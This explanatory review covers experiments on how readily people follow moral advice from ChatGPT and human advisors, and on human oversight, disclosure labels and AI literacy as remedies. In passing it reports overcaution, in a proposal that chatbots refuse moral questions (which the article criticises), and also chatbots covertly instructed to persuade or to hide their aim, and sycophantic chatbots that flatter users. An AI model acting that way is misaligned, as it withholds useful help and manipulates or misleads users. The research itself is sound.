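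Landes and colleagues compared the sources again, this time using everyday conflicts. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. In their first study, 189 people in the UK judged six such cases after reading selfish or altruistic advice. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Selfish advice moved answers about 13 points towards the selfish end of a 100-point slider. The label made no detectable difference to this effect (p = 0.70), although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

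The second study, with 490 people, gave some participants reason to distrust the machine. They first chatted with "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with secret instructions to be either helpful or useless. The useless version advised one participant with idle teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the quality of its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and that of the helpful version at 38. All participants then reconsidered a dilemma they had judged at the start, this time with competent advice that was the same for both versions. By the published estimates, selfish and altruistic advice moved answers 24 points apart after helpful conversations and 29 points apart after useless ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

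The study is a stronger test than a label because participants had seen the bad advice for themselves. But the final advice was sensible, and after reading it, participants raised their rating of the useless version to about zero. They may have been judging AdviceAI by its latest answer, which is more reasonable than ignoring its quality.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026, dissertation, University of Regensburg) likewise found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors in four studies. In one of them, participants got advice from both at once. When the two disagreed, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for the human.

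### Does it matter whether the advice comes with reasons?

The advice in the 2021 experiments came without arguments, so people who followed it must have deferred to it or supplied their own reasons. ChatGPT's advice does come with arguments, and Krügel expected that this might explain its influence. The May 2023 repeat of his first ChatGPT experiment tested this on the bridge dilemma. It reused two texts, each with one sentence of advice and several of argument. Some participants read the full text, and others read only the sentence of advice. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who passed both comprehension checks.

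Without reasons, 77 percent of the people whom ChatGPT advised to push approved of pushing, compared with 23 percent of those it advised against pushing, an effect of 54 percentage points. With reasons, the effect was 43 points. For the moral advisor, the effect was 59 points without reasons and 57 with them. Krügel and colleagues conclude that reasons made no difference.

This conclusion is better supported than their claim that naming ChatGPT makes no difference. A rough calculation from the percentages and group sizes gives a 95 percent confidence interval for how much ChatGPT's reasons changed the effect of advice, from an increase of about 2 percentage points to a decrease of about 24. For the moral advisor, reasons could have increased the effect by as much as about 11 points, which is still small compared with an effect of 57 points.

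But the researchers removed only ChatGPT's statement of the reasons. Readers know from the bridge dilemma that one death would prevent five, so anyone advised to push can think of the utilitarian argument on their own. And most people who are advised not to push already feel something is wrong with throwing a stranger off a bridge. The experiment shows that a few shallow sentences add nothing to what readers can think of themselves, but an argument that would not have occurred to them might have more influence.

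Landes and colleagues' third study is the strongest evidence against the idea that people will accept any advice. The researchers gave 663 people selfish advice from AdviceAI on an everyday dilemma and varied the justification. One group read good reasons. A second read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral description of the dilemma to keep the texts similar in length. Krügel's experiment did not control for length in this way. A third group read absurd reasons: laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply, and fortune-telling squirrels predicted that the seller would become a legend.

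The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way, so people were clearly reading the advice. Giving good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than giving none. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to advice that "seems good enough" and reject it only if they notice something obviously wrong. They had not predicted that bad reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result.

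The finding on good reasons also needs caution. The groups that read good reasons or none moved by a combined average of 8.4 points, which implies about 10 points for the group that read good reasons, 3 more than for the group that read a bare recommendation. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, about 8 or 9 points on this slider. They could easily have missed a 3-point difference, even though it would mean that reasons made the advice over 40 percent more effective.

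In both experiments, a bare recommendation could persuade people, and Landes and colleagues cite Krügel's result in support of their own. The two teams differ on how little attention people pay. Krügel and his co-authors write that people follow "any advice we get, reasoned or unreasoned", but they never tested advice with terrible reasons. Landes and colleagues' results with absurd reasons show that people do check the text, although the claim that laptops have feelings is easy to reject. Neither experiment tested whether people can spot a fluent but wrong argument, which a chatbot is more likely to produce.

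### Relief and rationalization

Krügel and his co-authors explain their result in two steps. A moral dilemma is distressing because every option is bad, so people welcome advice as an easy way out, whether or not the advice is good. Then they persuade themselves that it was sound. This second step is after-the-fact rationalization, or finding reasons for a judgment after making it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that much moral reasoning works this way.

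Their evidence for rationalization comes from ratings that participants gave after judging the dilemma, on scales from 0 to 6. Among those who had followed the advice, people advised by ChatGPT rated their advisor's moral authority lower than people advised by a moral advisor did, but rated the same text as more plausible.

| Ratings by people who followed the advice | ChatGPT | Moral advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
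| Authority of the advisor, with reasons | 2.79 | 3.19 |
| Authority of the advisor, without reasons | 2.29 | 2.83 |
| Plausibility of the advice, with reasons | 4.31 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility of the advice, without reasons | 3.49 | 3.13 |

Krügel and his co-authors read this as compensation. They think people who had followed a chatbot could not justify doing so by its authority, so they told themselves that its advice was convincing. The researchers think the opposite explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice plausible, is unlikely. In their view, it would require random assignment to have failed by putting people who happened to find the advice more plausible in the ChatGPT groups.

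It requires no such failure, because these ratings compare only people who chose to follow the advice. Suppose people follow advice if they find either the advisor authoritative or the argument plausible. Fewer people consider ChatGPT an authority, so a larger share of those who follow it will be people who found the argument plausible. Their average plausibility rating will therefore be higher even if nobody has rationalized anything.

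The plausibility ratings from all participants fit this alternative quite well. ChatGPT's advice scored only about 0.2 points higher than the moral advisor's (3.95 against 3.76 with reasons, 3.29 against 3.12 without), while the gap among those who followed the advice was 0.5 points with reasons and 0.4 without. Rationalization could produce the same pattern if people who rejected ChatGPT's advice also justified themselves, by calling it implausible. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking a random half of the participants to rate the advice before they judge the dilemma.

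A comparison that includes all participants is more informative. They found advice with reasons about 0.65 points more plausible than advice without, yet they didn't follow it more. Similarly, Landes and colleagues found that people who read good reasons reported rethinking their answers more than those who read none, but their answers did not move reliably further. In both experiments, people's comments on the quality of the advice were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. They may have been rationalizing, or they may have sincerely appreciated an argument for a conclusion that the recommendation alone had already led them to.

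Krügel and his co-authors did not measure distress or relief, so the first step of their explanation is a conjecture. Their preprint was published in *AI and Ethics* in 2026 as *Justification optional*, with a more cautious abstract in which advice "might" offer an easy escape from a dilemma. Relief is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because selling a laptop is hardly agonizing and a bare recommendation still swayed people. Saving effort, which Landes and colleagues favour, would explain both cases.

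Wolff found some evidence that advice brings relief. In his first study, 1,168 people, most of them German university students, judged nine dilemmas of varying difficulty with advice from an AI, advice from a human expert or no advice. Advice made the hardest dilemmas feel somewhat easier. In some of the less severe cases, it also made people feel less responsible for their decision.

But deontological advice, which appeals to duties and rules as Kant's ethics does, reliably moved Wolff's participants, while utilitarian advice had little effect. If people mainly wanted relief, both kinds should have worked equally well. The weak effect of utilitarian advice is also hard to reconcile with Krügel's American samples, in which between 63 and 78 percent approved of the push after advice to push, unless an unusually large share of those participants would have approved anyway. Unlike Krügel, Wolff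 had a group without advice and could measure the effect of each kind of advice separately. His participants were also much younger, at 22 on average against about 44 in Krügel's 2023 experiment on reasons, and they judged nine dilemmas instead of one.

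## Whether human oversight, disclosure or training would help

People who follow a machine's advice with little regard for its source or reasons may also be poor at stopping a machine that is about to do wrong. Many AI rules depend on people doing this, and call for a human in the loop, a person who can check or overrule a machine's decision. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. This requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved it to 2 December 2027, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

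### People as a check on machines

In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested the human in the loop through online experiments with a power-to-take game, in which player B decides how many of player A's 10 units to take. The researchers then added a second request. B gets the smaller of the two amounts requested, and A keeps the rest.

Slides from a seminar talk by Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, describe the versions. In one, an algorithm makes the second request, and in another, a third person does. B chooses without knowing the other request, so the algorithm or the third person acts as a check on B. In a further version, the algorithm asks first and B sees its request before answering, so B acts as a check on the algorithm.

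Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm's request is 8 units. B can protect A by asking for 3, which leaves A with 7. If B asks for 8 or more, the algorithm's request applies, so B gets 8 and A gets 2.

People in B's role asked for similar amounts whether an algorithm or a person checked them. Adding the algorithm as a check didn't change their requests compared with the plain game either. But they asked for more when they were the check and knew that the algorithm's request would not restrain theirs. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people exploit a machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them, and the slides call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". The researchers would therefore let the person decide and have the machine correct the decision.

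The same two requests lead to the same payments whoever moves first, so the versions differ in what B knows. Someone content with 5 units could still have asked for 5 after seeing the algorithm ask for 8. Perhaps the algorithm's large request made people feel less responsible for taking more, or perhaps they treated it as a hint about what was acceptable, much as they might treat advice. The word "exploit" fits the first explanation better, but the game doesn't separate the two. Either way, having the person commit to a decision before seeing the machine's may be a simpler fix than reversing the roles. A machine that corrects people can also only hold them to the limit it sets, so an algorithm that asks for 8 does nothing to restrain a person who asks for 7.

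The game differs from most professional oversight because B profits from the machine's bad decision. A doctor who reviews software's decisions usually gains nothing from accepting a bad one, except time. Krügel and Uhl worked with Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues on a study of this kind of overseer, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024). The researchers asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later judged the same images with predictions from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on only about half of them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

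The AI's errors were most persuasive when they were similar to the experts' own. If the AI's prediction was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate and wrong in the same direction, the prediction had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the first estimate had a weight of 0.25. If the two were more than 15 percentage points apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the prediction matched their mistake. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI overall, but a match with their own estimate seemed to matter slightly less. The researchers suspect that hurried experts accept the AI's prediction whatever it is.

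This analysis probably overstates the bias. It includes only cases in which the final estimate was wrong, so it leaves out experts who resisted a bad prediction and got the answer right. Also, when two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell which one the final estimate followed. The difference was much smaller (0.55 against 0.49) on a simpler measure of how far experts moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, where 1 means adopting the prediction entirely.

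*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), a companion paper by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues that Krügel did not co-write, found that the AI reduced the same experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But one common genetic test only requires knowing whether tumour cells make up at least 25 percent of the sample. On that question, experts replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases, and a wrong judgment with its correct one in 29. Some of these reversals would probably have happened anyway, since people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next.

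Oversight can therefore fail even when the overseer isn't greedy. A check works best when the checker tends to make different mistakes from the one being checked. This also limits the arrangement Krügel prefers, in which the person decides first and the machine corrects. That order gives the person less opportunity to exploit the machine's bad decisions, but a machine that makes the same mistake as the person will confirm it. The pathologists had also decided first, although two weeks earlier.

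### Telling people that a machine is advising them

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. The amendment that delayed the oversight rules left this disclosure duty in place, as Goodwin points out in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

Krügel and colleagues agree that people should always be told when advice comes from an AI, but they doubt that telling them protects anyone. In their experiments, naming ChatGPT as the source did not reliably weaken its influence, and participants in 2021 even followed an algorithm that they knew was modelled on convicted criminals.

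A larger experiment supports this doubt. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and their data ruled out a larger one.

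The label probably failed because 98 to 99 percent of participants knew they had been talking to an AI even without it. Krügel's moral advisor condition gave participants no clue that the advice came from an AI, so his experiment better tests disclosure to people who don't know. The British experiment is more relevant to ordinary chatbots.

A third group in the British experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which named the policy it would argue for and told it to hide that it was trying to persuade. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of such notices may fade as people get used to them, and that a campaign could lie about its purpose.

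This remedy works only if there is a purpose to disclose. The problem with ChatGPT's advice in 2022 was that it might argue the opposite in the next conversation. Disclosing that would mean telling users about the contradiction or showing them both answers, and Krügel's experiments did neither. A person who asks once gets only one answer, and in their preprint, Krügel and colleagues don't expect users to discover the inconsistency by themselves.

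Pablo Haya, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, observes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023) that the study did not report how much participants knew about how ChatGPT produces its answers, and suggests that people who understand this would be more cautious. The experiment gave participants only a one-line description of ChatGPT, at a time when few people can have been familiar with it. ChatGPT was far better known when the experiment was repeated in May 2023, with similar results, but people can be familiar with a product without understanding how it works. The experiments do not show whether disclosure would protect people who understand how ChatGPT works.

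### Chatbots that decline or argue both sides

Krügel and his co-authors changed their position on whether chatbots should answer moral questions. In the January 2023 preprint, they called rules against answering certain questions "a questionable remedy", because users had already found ways to make ChatGPT break its rules. In the version published that April, they wrote that chatbots should not give moral advice because chatbots are not moral agents. They recommended that a chatbot decline to answer if the answer requires a moral stance or, ideally, offer arguments on both sides with a caveat.

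The published paper keeps the old objection and adds a better one, so the change is smaller than it seems. Developers can easily train a chatbot to recognize the trolley dilemma, but everyday dilemmas are varied and subtle. The chatbot may miss one, and a naive user would not notice. For example, a person might ask for help writing a polite message telling an uncle that a promised laptop is no longer for sale. The request looks like a writing task, but the person is asking for help with breaking a promise. In their follow-up study, Krügel and colleagues also argue that a chatbot that declined to advise on any decision with a moral side would be "fairly useless", because so many ordinary decisions have one.

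The reason Krügel and his coauthors give for having chatbots decline moral questions is also weaker than they suggest. If a chatbot is not a moral agent, people have a reason not to defer to its verdict, but no reason to ignore its arguments. Refusing deprives users of any good advice the chatbot would have given.

An answer that argues both sides avoids these drawbacks, and Haya recommends that users ask for one. But if people follow advice mainly to escape a dilemma, as Krügel believes, a balanced answer won't help them do that, and they may ask again for a verdict. None of his trolley experiments included a balanced answer, so they can't show whether one would influence people's judgments.

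### Training users

Krügel and his co-authors prefer digital literacy as a remedy, meaning an understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do. Their one practical example is asking a chatbot for alternative arguments, and they leave how to teach such habits to future research. The European Commission and EU member states are also expected to promote AI literacy more actively after the amendment to the AI Act, according to Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026).

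Krügel's experiments tested disclosure but not training. The best evidence on training comes from politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in which a chatbot tried to change participants' views, usually by arguing against them. Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that people can instruct them to persuade. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled the raw differences. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect.

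A general warning therefore seems to work about as well as disclosing a chatbot's actual instructions, and it doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote them. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, and the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Much of the warning concerned hidden motives, which were not the problem with ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma. Reducing a chatbot's influence on people also does not necessarily improve their judgment, and Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

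Longer training can change how people use a chatbot. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Two days later the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested questions that sometimes left out important details. After accepting such a question, workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Science problems, unlike the bridge dilemma, have agreed answers that pupils can learn to check a chatbot against.

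Training can also improve the advice itself. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After training in how to write prompts, participants got advice that repeated their own mistakes less often. The advice still repeated some of them, and the researchers doubt that AI literacy alone is enough.

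Krügel and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. People followed a human moral advisor as readily as ChatGPT, so understanding chatbots isn't enough. In the follow-up study, they argue that many people are easy to influence because they lack a firm moral stance. They therefore call for ethical literacy, meaning firm, considered moral convictions that people can use to judge advice, and expect that a critical approach to AI "will come naturally" once people have it.

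They did not measure how firm anyone's convictions were, so their data can't show that people with firmer convictions resisted the advice better. The pathology study also gives a reason to doubt that they would. Its experts had years of practice and their own estimates, yet they seemed to rely on the AI most when it repeated their mistakes. Firm convictions may help people reject a chatbot that contradicts them, but offer little protection when it flatters them, as chatbots often do. To resist flattery, people would have to be willing to question their own convictions as well as the chatbot.
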